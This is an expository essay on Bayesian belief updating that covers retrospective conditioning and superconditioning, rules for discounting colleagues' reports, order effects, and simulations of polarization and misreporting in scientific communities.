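*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) starts from a case close to the running example. You have given a probability to each of the eight ways three future operations of a new kind could turn out. A colleague then tells you that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This is relevant, but no combination of your eight outcomes expresses it, so you can't condition on it. One remedy, which Diaconis and Zabell call retrospective conditioning, is to pretend you haven't heard the news, assign probabilities to a larger set of possibilities that includes it, and then condition.

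They prove exactly when a change of belief could have come about in this way. Let P(ω) be the old probability of each possibility ω, and P\*(ω) the new one. The change can be represented as conditioning in a larger space if and only if there is a constant B such that

P\*(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every ω.

When there are finitely many possibilities, this forbids only one thing, which is giving a positive probability to something that had none before.

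The proof shows how to build the larger space. Suppose a colleague sneezes and the listener's credence in H, that the treatment works, jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. The largest ratio of new to old probability is 0.9/0.5, so B can be 1.8. The proof then adds an event S whose joint probability with each possibility is the new probability divided by B. That gives 0.5 for "H and S" and about 0.056 for "not-H and S". S is then certain if the treatment works and has a probability of 1/9 if it doesn't, so conditioning on S takes the listener from 0.5 to 0.9. If S is labeled "the colleague sneezed", the jump has a Bayesian model, but the construction doesn't explain why a sneeze should be nine times as likely when the treatment works.

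The theorem is a little stricter when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, conditioning can always turn a geometric distribution into a Poisson one, but never the reverse, because the geometric distribution gives so much more probability to very large numbers that no B is big enough.

Diaconis and Zabell have reservations about retrospective conditioning. People find it very hard to set aside what they have just heard. The method also saves no work, because choosing the joint probability of each claim and the report amounts to choosing the new probability of the claim. If a listener first settles on 0.62 and then looks for reporting probabilities that produce it, those probabilities do not justify 0.62.

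Philosophers now call this kind of representation superconditioning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, accepts that the extra propositions may be mathematical artefacts, but he thinks it matters whether they exist. If a change of belief is not conditioning in any larger space, no evidence could have produced it, and it was probably not learning. He also describes Brian Skyrms's idea of an automaton whose credences shift for reasons its engineer cannot see, while at the level of its machine language it is conditioning on ordinary propositions. Human perception may work similarly.

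It can be hard to know in advance what the larger space should contain. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) discusses someone who learns that a die is biased so that its average roll is 5, which is not an event in the space of six outcomes. Judy Benjamin, the lost soldier whom Grünwald and Halpern discuss, had the same difficulty before headquarters radioed her. A listener who has a colleague's report is better placed than most, because the extra propositions she needs are about what the colleague would have said in other circumstances, and she can ask whether they are true.

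### Everything the colleague might have said

Suppose a listener takes every favourable report at face value and ignores every unfavourable one. A favourable report raises her credence that the treatment works from 0.5 to 0.7, and an unfavourable report leaves it at 0.5. Taken separately, the first response fits a model with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the second fits a model with a ratio of 1. But if the colleague always gives one of the two reports, no single disposition can have both ratios. A colleague who is more likely to say "favourable" when the treatment works than when it doesn't must be less likely to say "unfavourable" when it works, so the listener should lower her credence when she hears "unfavourable".

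In general, a rule has a Bayesian model only if the listener's prior is an average of her possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the reports that lead to them. Huttegger proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the number of possible posteriors is finite. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, the economists Bohren and Hauser (2024) also require every possible posterior to have some weight, since a report with probability zero can't be conditioned on. With one hypothesis and two possible reports, one report must therefore raise the listener's credence and the other must lower it, unless neither has any effect.

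Bohren and Hauser note that well-known models of overreaction, partisan bias and confirmation bias all satisfy the condition. A milder version of the listener who likes good news also satisfies it. She still takes favourable reports at face value but discounts unfavourable ones by 0.8, so her credence ends at 0.7 or 0.46. Those credences average to 0.5 if she gives a favourable report a probability of 1/6. In the Bayesian model that fits her, the colleague never invents good news and reports two out of three favourable trials as unfavourable. Her partiality to good news therefore makes sense if the colleague is prejudiced against the treatment. If the colleague is known to believe in the treatment, the model still exists, but its assumptions about the colleague are absurd.

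Bohren and Hauser suggest a further check, asking people what they expect to believe. If this listener says she expects a favourable report half the time, the average of her future credences is 0.58 rather than 0.5, and no model fits both her rule and her forecast. When a model exists, the rule and the forecast together determine it uniquely. The rule alone may not determine it. For instance, if the colleague could say "favourable", say "unfavourable" or keep silent, several sets of probabilities might lead to the same three posteriors.

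The distance rule satisfies the condition for every x up to 1, because in that range it is equivalent to the honest-or-invented model. With x = 0.4, a listener at 0.5 expects to end at 0.62 or 0.38 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5. Anti-updating also satisfies the condition. With x = 1.2, the listener moves to 0.46 after a favourable report and 0.54 after an unfavourable one, and the average is still 0.5. The condition requires the two reports to move the listener's belief in opposite directions, but either report can be the one that raises it.

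Even a listener who ignores all bad news can be modeled as Bayesian if she thinks she might receive a report that never comes. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example of someone who starts at 0.5 and always becomes more confident, moving to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to certainty otherwise. No model with just two signals fits this. But suppose she also gave probability 0.4375 to a third signal that would prove her wrong. The other two signals could then both be good news while her expected belief after the signal stayed at 0.5, even though the third signal never arrives.

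Molavi proves that this trick nearly always works. In his setting, an observer sees the beliefs of a very large population but doesn't know what signals its members thought possible. The observer can reject the hypothesis that they are Bayesians only if someone gives positive probability to something that previously had zero probability. For finitely many possibilities, this is the same weak condition that Diaconis and Zabell found for a single change in beliefs. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, likewise conclude that "anything goes" unless something restricts what experimental subjects may suppose about the experiment.

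For the listener who hears only good news, the trick might look like this:

| What she thinks the colleague may say | Probability if the treatment works | Probability if it doesn't | Credence in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Favourable" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "Unfavourable" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "I have proof that it doesn't work" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The listener, unlike an outside observer, can check this. If the table describes how the colleague talks about treatments in general, 40% of her reports on useless ones should be of the third kind. The probability that ten reports on treatments now known to be useless would include none of that kind is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.006. A colleague reporting on one trial can say only a few things, and the listener usually knows what they are, so it is reasonable to rule out imaginary reports and hold the listener to the stricter condition.

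A set of posteriors can satisfy that condition and still be defective. Huttegger describes a person who will end up with one of two opinions and, whichever she holds, will give only a 10% probability to holding it. The change has a Bayesian model as long as her prior is an average of the two opinions, even though she will be badly wrong about which one she holds. Huttegger concludes that having a model is at best necessary for rational learning.

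### A disposition someone might have

Noor and Yang complain that economists who look for a Bayesian model behind odd behaviour usually ask only whether one exists. They also want a plausible reason why the person would hold that model, and they suggest that she doesn't fully trust what she has been told about the source.

Suppose someone tells the listener how likely a source is to make report R if H is true, σ(R|H), and if H is false, σ(R|not-H). A Bayesian who accepts these figures needs only their ratio, which is why the talkative colleague and the taciturn one earlier had the same effect on the listener. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity. A listener who doubts σ should also consider the absolute values, as in the example of the sister's text message.

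They therefore drop Homogeneity and keep the other conditions that a trusting Bayesian satisfies. The most important one concerns bets. If the listener would prefer bet f to bet g whichever of two sources had produced the report, she should also prefer f when she doesn't know which source it was. Someone who breaks this condition can lose money for nothing, by paying to swap f for g and then swapping back once she learns the source. Noor and Yang prove that, given some technical assumptions, a listener who meets the remaining conditions must update by

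P(H|R) = [τσ(R|H) + (1 − τ)ρ(R|H)] × P(H) / P(R),

where P(R) is the sum of the numerator and the matching term for not-H. The number τ is her trust in the stated source, and ρ is an alternative account of where reports come from. The proof works by showing that the rule must carry straight lines of likelihoods to straight lines of posteriors, and then applying a theorem from projective geometry that leaves few rules with that property. One listener keeps the same τ and the same ρ for every source description that this informant might give her.

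Such a listener can look as if she has confirmation bias. Suppose her credence in H is 0.9 and the colleague is honest, but she thinks there is a 0.4 probability that he tosses a coin to decide what to report. She expects an unfavourable report with probability 0.34 from an honest colleague and 0.5 from a coin-tosser, so an unfavourable report lowers her trust from 0.6 to 0.50. A favourable report raises it to 0.66. She therefore gives more weight to the reports she expected. If she met many treatments like this one, 90% of which worked, her average credence after one honest report on each would be 0.906 instead of the correct 0.9. For a sceptic who starts at 0.1 and meets treatments of which 10% work, the average would be 0.094. The effect is small here, but it moves the two listeners further apart, even though their only mistake is to doubt an honest colleague.

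Lord, Ross and Lepper found a stronger effect in 1979. People on both sides of the debate about capital punishment read the same mixed evidence and became more convinced of what they already believed. In Noor and Yang's model, people who share one alternative ρ can't respond like this. The prior does not affect whether one favourable and one unfavourable report together support H, so both sides can become more confident only if they suspect different things about the source. A believer would have to suspect it of inventing bad news, and a sceptic would have to suspect it of inventing good news.

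The distance rule appears to fit the formula, with trust τ equal to 1 − x, but its alternative changes whenever the listener's forecast does. That alternative is a colleague who, whatever happened, says "favourable" with probability P(E), the listener's own forecast. If a believer at 0.9 used this alternative to interpret a mixed pair of reports, with x = 0.4 throughout, she would suppose that 66% of invented reports are favourable. She would then give the unfavourable report more weight and fall to 0.89, the opposite of what Lord and colleagues observed.

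The changing alternative also explains why the distance rule violates one of Noor and Yang's conditions. They classify rules that average the prior with the Bayesian answer as satisfying Homogeneity but violating another condition, which requires that the odds between two hypotheses not depend on how well a third predicted the report. Suppose the listener gives equal credence to three hypotheses about the chance of a favourable trial, two of which put it at 0.7 and 0.3. With x = 0.5, a favourable report makes the odds between these two 10:7 if the third hypothesis puts the chance at 0.9, and 8:5 if it puts it at 0.1. If the listener instead suspected the colleague of deciding the report by coin toss half the time, the odds would be 3:2 in both cases. The distance rule gives different odds because the third hypothesis affects what the listener expects to hear, and so what she supposes the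 colleague would invent.

The model is harder to believe with more than one listener. As the earlier comparison showed, listeners at 0.1 and 0.9 attribute different inventions to the same colleague. They also disagree about how often she invents. If her credence is 0.9 and m = 1, a listener who agrees with her thinks she never makes anything up, a listener at 0.5 thinks she does so 40% of the time, and a listener at 0.1 thinks she does so 80% of the time. A flatterer who made up whatever each listener expected to hear could come close to fitting these descriptions in private conversations, but not in a published report that all three read. At most one of them can be right about her, and the rule gives them no reason to look for evidence about which.

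People seem to doubt what they are told about sources. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the stated process. This result and Saeed's finding about rare signals support the idea that people mix the stated source with an alternative one, but we can't tell from them what alternative people have in mind for a particular colleague.

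A more direct method is to ask people what likelihoods they assume. Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, proposes an experiment that collects these judgements as well as people's final beliefs, to separate mistakes in assessing evidence from mistakes in combining it with a prior. A similar experiment on reports could ask listeners how often they think a given colleague announces a favourable result after each kind of trial. If their answers matched the probabilities implied by the distance rule, the implicit model would describe something they actually believe.

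### Several reports

Suppose the listener and two colleagues, Ann and Beth, all have a credence of 0.5 in H, and m = 2. Ann reports a favourable trial and Beth an unfavourable one. The two trials are equally good evidence in opposite directions, so the listener's credence should still be 0.5 after both reports.

If she hears Ann first, there is no distance between them, so she believes the report completely and moves to 0.7. She is now 0.2 away from Beth and discounts Beth's report by 0.4. Believing it would take her back to 0.5, so she ends at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. If she hears Beth first, she goes down to 0.3 and then up to 0.42. The same two reports leave her leaning towards the treatment or against it, depending on who spoke first. (If Beth had also heard and believed Ann's report, she would have moved to 0.7 as well, and the listener would have trusted her completely and returned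 to 0.5.)

This does not mean that the listener has no Bayesian model. At each step her credence is the average of the credences she might have next, and by Huttegger's results, a series of changes with that property can be represented as conditioning from start to finish. The model has to give a probability to each ordered pair of reports:

| First report | Second report | Probability if the treatment works | Probability if it doesn't | Final credence in H |
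|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 0.456 | 0.124 | 0.79 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.58 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 0.176 | 0.244 | 0.42 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 0.124 | 0.456 | 0.21 |

A defender of the rule can therefore reply that order is itself evidence. In this model, a success followed by a failure is more likely if the treatment works.

To see what the reply commits her to, suppose Ann and Beth have each sealed a report in an envelope, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which to open first. Under the rule, she is certain that Ann's report is honest if she opens it first, but if she opens it after Beth's unfavourable one, she thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Ann made it up. The coin can't have affected what Ann wrote, and anyone who accepts this and conditions on everything she has read must end with the same credence that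 Ann's report is honest, whichever report she opened first.

In other circumstances, the order of reports can matter. Colleagues may announce good results quickly and delay bad ones, so an early report means something different from a late one. Or Beth may have heard Ann's report before reading her own messy records. In such cases the listener should work out the effect of order from how the colleagues behave, and that effect may conflict with the distance rule. If hearing about Ann's success inclines Beth to read messy records as favourable, an unfavourable report from Beth becomes more credible, but under the distance rule the listener would discount it.

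Most of the order effect comes from the listener's trust shifting with her credence. Fixing x at 0.5 for both colleagues nearly removes it. She then ends at 0.496 after a favourable report followed by an unfavourable one, and at 0.504 after the reverse. The small remaining gap comes from how she models invented reports. A favourable first report raises her forecast of a favourable trial from 0.5 to 0.54, so under the rule she assumes that 54% of the next colleague's inventions are favourable, which makes an unfavourable report slightly more convincing. If she instead keeps one model throughout, in which each colleague is honest half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, a favourable report multiplies the odds of H by 1.5, an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5, and she returns to exactly 0.5.

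Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study the same averaging rule, which psychologists proposed in the 1960s to describe how people underreact to data. They give a Bayesian model that reproduces the rule. In this model, each observation comes partly from the hypothesis in question and partly from the person's current forecast. The forecast changes after every observation, so the person needs a new model each time. The rule's result also depends on whether the same data arrive in one message or two. With x = 0.5, a listener ends at 0.69 if she hears of two favourable trials in separate messages, and at 0.67 if she hears of both at once. Bervoets and colleagues cite Daniel Benjamin's review of experiments in which people also reach different beliefs depending on whether they receive the same data one piece at a time or all together.

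A Bayesian's trust can change as evidence comes in without causing any of this. Suppose m = 1 and the colleague is certain of H. The discount is then 1 − P(H), the listener's probability that the colleague is wrong about the treatment. The listener might assume that a colleague who is right about the treatment reports honestly and one who is wrong tosses a coin. Then a favourable report followed by an unfavourable one would take the listener from 0.5 to 0.58 and then to 0.46. The opposite order would take her to 0.375 and then to the same 0.46. Her trust rises or falls with each report, but each new report also changes how she interprets the earlier one. The distance rule gives 0.475 in one order and 0.483 in the other, because under that rule the listener never reconsiders a report she has already used.

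### Does Jeffrey conditionalization have the same fault?

Jeffrey's rule can also give different answers when updates come in a different order. If one experience sets your credence in E to 0.8 and a later one sets it to 0.3, you end at 0.3. In the reverse order, you end at 0.8. The rule's defenders reasonably reply that this is fine if each number is your verdict on everything you have experienced so far. A glimpse that moves you from 0.8 to 0.3 is different evidence from one that moves you from 0.5 to 0.3.

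Even so, the order of updates sometimes makes no difference. In an example from Diaconis and Zabell, four people are equally likely to be a thief. Two are left-handed and two are women, and exactly one is both. Evidence raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 0.8, and further evidence raises the probability that the thief is a woman to 0.7. The probability that the thief is the left-handed woman ends at 0.56 in either order. Diaconis and Zabell prove that two such updates give the same result in both orders exactly when neither update, made first, would change the probabilities that the other sets. Here, learning about the thief's handedness doesn't change the probability that the thief is a woman.

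Two trials of one treatment do not meet this condition, because a favourable first trial makes a favourable second one more likely. Suppose the listener sets her credence that a trial was favourable to 0.8 whenever a colleague says it was, and to 0.2 whenever a colleague says it wasn't. If she hears a favourable report and then an unfavourable one, her credence in H ends at 0.488. If she hears them in the reverse order, it ends at 0.512.

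The defence of Jeffrey's rule doesn't help the listener, because it relies on the fact that nobody can describe the evidence in a glimpse apart from its effect on the person who had it. A report can be described separately from its effect. Ann wrote the same words whether the listener read them first or second, so the evidence is the same and only the listener's response has changed. To respond consistently, the listener should fix the factor by which each report multiplies the odds of its own trial, and let the resulting credence depend on her starting credence. If a favourable report multiplies those odds by 4 and an unfavourable one divides them by 4, she ends at 0.5 in both orders. Upco is independent of order for the same reason.

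A discounting rule can have this property too. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (Strzalecki 2024) describes a person who chooses new credences by balancing closeness to her old ones against fit with the data. If she gives the two aims equal weight, she gets Bayes' rule. If she trusts her model of the data less and gives fit a smaller weight λ, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio raised to the power λ. With λ = 0.5, a favourable trial multiplies the odds of H by 1.53 and an unfavourable one divides them by the same amount, so order doesn't matter. A listener would update in the same way if she thought that colleagues were honest about 52% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin to decide what to report. If λ depended on how far each colleague's credence was from her own, order would matter again.

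Bervoets and colleagues defend averaging without relying on an implicit model. Suppose trials are favourable 60% of the time, so both of the listener's hypotheses are wrong. A Bayesian who considers only 0.7 and 0.3 will become certain of 0.7, the closer of the two, and keep forecasting 0.7. Someone who averages the Bayesian answer with her old credence, and gives the Bayesian answer less and less weight as data accumulate, can settle at a credence of 0.75 in H. Her forecast is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, which is correct. This requires the weight on the Bayesian answer to shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n for the nth observation. Under the distance rule, the weights depend on how far away her colleagues are, so the result does not carry over directly.

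## What the assumptions do in a group of inquirers

When everyone in a research community discounts reports by the same rule, one person's mistake can affect what the others learn. A scientist who wrongly distrusts her colleagues may give up on a treatment, and then nobody learns the results of the trials she would have run. O'Connor and Weatherall built their simulations to see how far a community can go wrong in this way when everyone reports their data honestly.

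### Communities that use the distance rule

Each simulated community has 2 to 20 scientists and two treatments. Everyone knows that the old treatment works half the time. The new one might be slightly better or slightly worse, and H is now the hypothesis that it is better. H is true in every run, and the new treatment's success rate is set between 50.1% and 80%. The scientists start with random credences in H. In each round, those at 0.5 or above give the new treatment to a fixed number of patients, between 1 and 100, and tell everyone how many recovered. Those below 0.5 use the old treatment and produce no evidence about H. Everyone then updates, trusting their own data completely and discounting other people's by the distance rule. O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

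With full trust (m = 0), every run ended in consensus, usually on the truth. When the scientists ignored colleagues whose beliefs were too far from their own, 50% of runs across all settings ended in polarization, 40% in true consensus and 10% in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings included. A run also counts as polarized if a single scientist holds out against the rest, which helps explain why larger communities polarized slightly more often.

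Two people's beliefs can move further apart even when the same data shift both in the same direction. In the earlier example with m = 2, a report of seven successes in ten patients took the sceptic from 0.3 to 0.45 and the believer who ran the trial from 0.6 to 0.88, so the gap between them grew from 0.3 to 0.43. If the sceptic had started at 0.2, she would have moved only to 0.27, leaving a gap of 0.61, and she would have ignored the believer's next report. If she had fully trusted the first report, she would have reached 0.56 from the same starting point and begun testing the treatment herself.

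Because scientists ignore anyone whose credence differs from their own by 1/m or more, believers who are nearly certain cannot influence a sceptic whose credence is below about 1 − 1/m. This threshold is 0.09 for m = 1.1, 0.33 for m = 1.5 and 0.5 for m = 2. At m = 1 the believers can still influence everyone, and every community eventually agrees.

This threshold matters because, on the honest-or-invented model, a sceptic who ignores the believers must be certain that their data are invented. If she left even a small chance that they were honest, their evidence could gradually change her mind. A commenter on Davis's post suggested capping the discount just below 1 and expected everyone to find the truth given enough observations, which is a little too optimistic because a community can still agree on the old treatment and stop collecting data. O'Connor and Weatherall also found that when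 influence falls off steeply with distance, it can take so long to work that polarization is stable for practical purposes.

Even at m = 1, consensus took two or three times as long on average as with full trust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* repeats this comparison and adds a milder discount of d² and a harsher one of √d. These are the average numbers of rounds before communities reached the truth, among those that did:

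| Scientists | Patients each treats per round | Advantage of the new treatment | Full trust | Discount d² | Discount d (m = 1) | Discount √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.1 points | 5,121 | 7,867 | 14,649 | 19,215 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.1 points | 1,287 | 1,955 | 3,233 | 7,499 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.1 points | 419 | 688 | 1,575 | 2,987 |
| 64 | 64 | 1 point | 5 | 6 | 13 | 22 |

Anti-updating usually makes things worse. The believers' good results now push the sceptics' credence below 0.01, including that of sceptics whom a moderate colleague might have persuaded. Polarization was slightly more common in these runs, and more scientists ended with false beliefs.

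O'Connor and Weatherall compare their polarized communities with doctors who disagree about chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians doubt that the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics and regard the doctors who treat it at length as quacks. Those doctors think the sceptics are influenced by industry. One remedy O'Connor and Weatherall suggest is a review by neutral researchers, whom both sides might trust more than they trust each other. Under O'Connor and Weatherall's rule, this could work for a while. With m = 1.5, a sceptic with credence 0.2 ignores a believer at 0.99 but discounts a reviewer at 0.5 by only 0.45. But if the evidence raised the reviewer's credence to 0.87, the sceptic would ignore her too.

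### Several questions at once

Weatherall and O'Connor wanted to know why people who disagree about one subject so often disagree about unrelated ones. In their extension of the model, scientists investigate two or three unrelated treatments at once, and trust depends on the straight-line distance between their sets of credences. Two scientists who differ by 0.3 on one treatment and 0.4 on another are 0.5 apart. With two treatments the greatest possible distance is √2, so stable polarization becomes possible once m exceeds about 0.71. For a given m, stable polarization is also more common than when trust on each treatment depends only on credences about that treatment.

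In one version, half the community is certain that the first treatment is better than the standard one, and the other half is certain that it is worse. They then investigate a second treatment. If m = 1, the beliefs of people in opposite camps are at least 1 apart, so they ignore each other's trials of the second treatment even when they agree about it. People in the same camp still listen to each other, so each camp reaches its own consensus. If the two camps reach different conclusions, opinions about the two treatments are perfectly correlated. Opinions about the first treatment never change, so these opinions could equally represent political party membership or some other social identity.

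Weatherall and O'Connor scored each scientist's final belief on each question as true or false and calculated the absolute correlation between the scores. They compared this with control runs in which trust on each question depended only on beliefs about that question. Over 1,024 runs per setting, basing trust on several beliefs raised the correlation, whether the community was already divided or formed both opinions from scratch. The correlation was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. When mistrust (m) is high, the camps split, and two questions can produce four factions, one for each combination of beliefs. With three questions, the increase over the control runs was generally smaller.

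Chance determines which beliefs go together, so a correlation between beliefs does not by itself show that they belong to a common ideology. Davis found similar factions in his own version, with 200 scientists, three questions and m = 2. Some scientists reached the truth about all three questions, while others settled into groups that were wrong about at least one.

People can also polarize on several questions at once when they all trust the same source completely. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2026) gives an example that can be restated with two treatments. A sceptic gives each treatment a 0.375 chance of working, and a believer gives each 0.625. Both learn that either both treatments work or neither does. The sceptic had thought it three times as likely that both fail as that both work, so her credence in each falls to 0.25. The believer had thought the reverse, so his credence in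 each rises to 0.75. This division lasts only if the evidence never reveals which of the two possibilities is true. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, the trials provide evidence about each treatment separately, so the sceptics stay wrong only because they do not believe what they hear.

### Bayesians who revise their trust

Under the distance rule, people distrust each other because they disagree about H. Henderson and Gebharter asked whether Bayesians could polarize without this link, if their views about H and about their sources were independent at the start. They used Bovens and Hartmann's reliable-or-random model, with sources that report directly on whether H is true. In their example, an unreliable source gives a favourable report 40% of the time. Alice and Bob hear a favourable report from one source and an unfavourable report from another:

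| | Trust in the favourable source | Trust in the unfavourable source | Credence in H before | Credence in H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Alice, starting from Bob's credence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Bob, starting from Alice's credence | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Alice and Bob move apart in the first two rows and closer together in the last two. If both had started at 0.5, Alice would have ended at 0.69 and Bob at 0.43, so people who agree about H can end up disagreeing just because they have different expectations about the sources.

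If Alice and Bob differed only in their credences in H, they would still have to move in the same direction. A single report cannot polarize them either, because the worst source in this model reports at random, so its favourable reports are never evidence against H. Henderson and Gebharter found that even mixed reports produce polarization for at most a quarter of the possible combinations of trust. They think this fits follow-up experiments in which only some people polarized, and not often.

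Alice and Bob can still polarize about a source. A favourable report raises Alice's trust in the source, because she expected H to be true, and lowers Bob's, because he expected it to be false. This cannot make their beliefs about H diverge later if they started with the same trust in the source and each keeps track of how H and the source's reliability are connected, because the likelihood ratio of the whole series of reports doesn't depend on anyone's prior for H.

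In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) used Laputa to simulate groups of 50 people who could investigate a claim themselves and tell each other what they believed. They varied the starting opinions and the amount of trust across 285 kinds of group. Every kind polarized to some degree, and most polarized as far as possible.

Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause of the polarization by changing one feature of Laputa at a time. Polarization persisted when people never revised their trust, when they needed new information before repeating a claim, and when the network had fewer connections. They concluded that Laputa leaves out higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person has handled her other evidence. People in Laputa don't become less confident in their own investigations when they find that their peers disagree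 with them, though they should.

Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, replies that this cannot be the root cause, because groups in Laputa can polarize even when nobody investigates anything. In such groups, lowering people's trust in their own investigations would change nothing. He blames two other features of the model: people judge a message partly by whether they expected it, and they allow that a source may be systematically wrong. In one of his examples, Mary starts with a belief of 0.75 in a claim and trusts a source at 0.54, while John starts at 0.25 and trusts it at 0.46. When the source says that the claim is true, Mary rises to 0.78 and John, who thinks the source is wrong slightly more often than right, falls to 0.22. One report is enough to move them further apart because a source in Laputa can be worse than random.

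In that example John and Mary disagree about the source from the start, as Henderson and Gebharter's result would suggest. Another of Olsson's examples has a different explanation, because John and Mary both start out trusting the source at 0.5, with the same symmetrical spread of uncertainty around that value. The source makes its claim twice. The first message doesn't change their credences, but it raises Mary's trust to 0.51 and lowers John's to 0.49. The second message then moves their credences apart, to 0.757 for Mary and 0.243 for John.

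A Bayesian who kept track of the whole series of messages would not change their credence in the claim, because, given Olsson's figures for John and Mary's uncertainty, the probability of two true messages if the claim is true is 0.26, and so is the probability of two false messages if it is false. John and Mary polarize because they update locally, one message at a time. Local updating can't explain all the polarization in Laputa, since some remained when people never revised their trust, but it means that Laputa's results sometimes differ from what full conditionalization would give.

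Olsson also argues that polarization can be good for a group, because it sometimes raises the average credence in the truth. If Mary starts at 0.75 and John at 0.1, and the claim is true, they end near 1 and 0, and the average rises from 0.425 to about 0.5. But John is now nearly certain of something false, and by the squared-error measure that Merdes and colleagues used, the pair's average error rises from 0.44 to about 0.50. Whether the group has gained depends on how heavily one penalizes confident errors.

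### Is the habit or the assumption at fault?

O'Connor and Weatherall blame the damage on a whole community following a reasonable habit, while Davis blames a false assumption about colleagues. Much of the simulation evidence supports Davis. When m is 0, every scientist has a true belief about her colleagues' honesty, and stable polarization disappears. The habit also harms the scientist who follows it, since a sceptic who ignores good data usually ends up wrong.

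Accurate trust does not always produce the best result for a group. When Weatherall and O'Connor raised m from 0 to about 0.71 in communities that were already divided on one question, the share of true beliefs on the other question rose slightly. They think mild distrust slows people down, so a few unlucky trials are less likely to make everyone abandon the better treatment. *Ignorance in Social Networks* describes a similar trade-off that Kevin Zollman found in 2007. Small communities in which everyone hears everyone else's results find the truth faster than those in which each person hears only two neighbours, but they also settle on the wrong answer more often.

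A group can also polarize without any distrust. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), people meet in pairs and exchange evidence in good faith, including evidence against their own views. They are more likely to meet people who agree with them, and those people mostly have evidence for the view they share. As opinions diverge, these meetings become more common and deepen the division. Davis's diagnosis doesn't cover this case, because people are right to believe what they hear. They go wrong because they hear unrepresentative evidence.

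### When colleagues do misreport

Several commenters on Davis's post asked what would happen if some reports were false. One proposed making one agent in a thousand a liar who always lies in the same direction, while the rest start with accurate beliefs about how common liars are. He guessed that factions would appear only above some threshold of dishonesty. The commenter who thought discounting might beat full trust when people shade their evidence argued that if most people start out wrong, full trust could bring everyone to the wrong answer, whereas distrust would at least leave some factions that were right. He suspected that better strategies exist but are slower, and that with enough dishonesty and weak enough evidence no strategy works.

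In the running example, suppose believers report a fraction f of their unfavourable trials as favourable. If the treatment is useless, a share 0.3 + 0.7f of their reports will be favourable. A fully trusting listener multiplies her odds that the treatment works by 7/3 for each favourable report and divides them by 7/3 for each unfavourable one, so in the long run her belief follows the majority of reports. If f is above 2/7, most reports on a useless treatment are favourable, and she becomes certain that it works.

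A sceptic who ignores the believers avoids this mistake, but she would also ignore them if the treatment did work. A listener who knows f gets the right answer in both cases. With f = 0.5, she multiplies her odds by only 1.31 for each favourable report and still divides them by 2.33 for each unfavourable one. If the treatment is useless, 35% of the reports will be unfavourable, which is enough to outweigh the favourable ones. This supports Davis's view that trust should match trustworthiness, but the commenters can reply that listeners rarely know f and may never be able to learn it from reports alone.

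A simulation could settle much of this dispute by letting scientists misreport towards their current beliefs at various rates. It would have to include runs in which the new treatment is worse. In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations the new treatment is always better and only its supporters report on it, so exaggeration would push everyone towards the truth. The simulation should compare full trust, the distance rule, listeners who know the rate of misreporting, and listeners who have to estimate it from a few audited trials. The commenters would be right if the distance rule beat full trust above some rate of misreporting. If communities that knew the rate still polarized, false assumptions about colleagues could not fully explain polarization.

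No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to make this exact comparison, though several study parts of it. An earlier simulation by Holman and Bruner, which O'Connor and Weatherall discuss, includes an agent who tests only the worse treatment and reports inflated success. The other scientists did better when they could reduce their trust in a source whose data looked improbable to them. The biased agent still influenced some of them, because his earlier reports had made his later ones look plausible. However, his bias was fixed and did not depend on his current beliefs.

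*Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) adds unreliable informants to a network whose members know how common such informants are. It compares members who disregard this knowledge with members who respond by distrusting the information around them. This tests whether general caution helps when distrust does not depend on disagreement. *Why do rational people believe lies online?* (Northeastern Global News) describes related simulations in which doctors might invent a trial favouring the drug they know best, or pick a drug at random and make up data for it. Amil Mohanan, one of the researchers, says that these two kinds of lie lead to very different overall outcomes.

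Casini (2026), in *Bayesian Epistemology in the Age of Disinformation, Bologna, 4–5 December*, summarises simulations by Klee Schöppl in which industry misleads scientists by selectively reporting evidence. This can greatly increase both error and polarization, though the size of the increase depends on the scientists' norms about what to assert and share. At the same workshop, Jürgen Landes showed that groups can polarize even when they are equally reliable, if they disagree about how much the sources inside and outside their own group depend on one another. For example, someone who thinks her opponents all repeat a single source will count their reports as one.

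In *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs*, simulated people judge claims and speakers together and can see objective signs of deception. They use limited Bayesian reasoning to cope with ordinary deceit. When some of them also flatter others or promote themselves, the rest may learn to disregard the signs that would have exposed these speakers.

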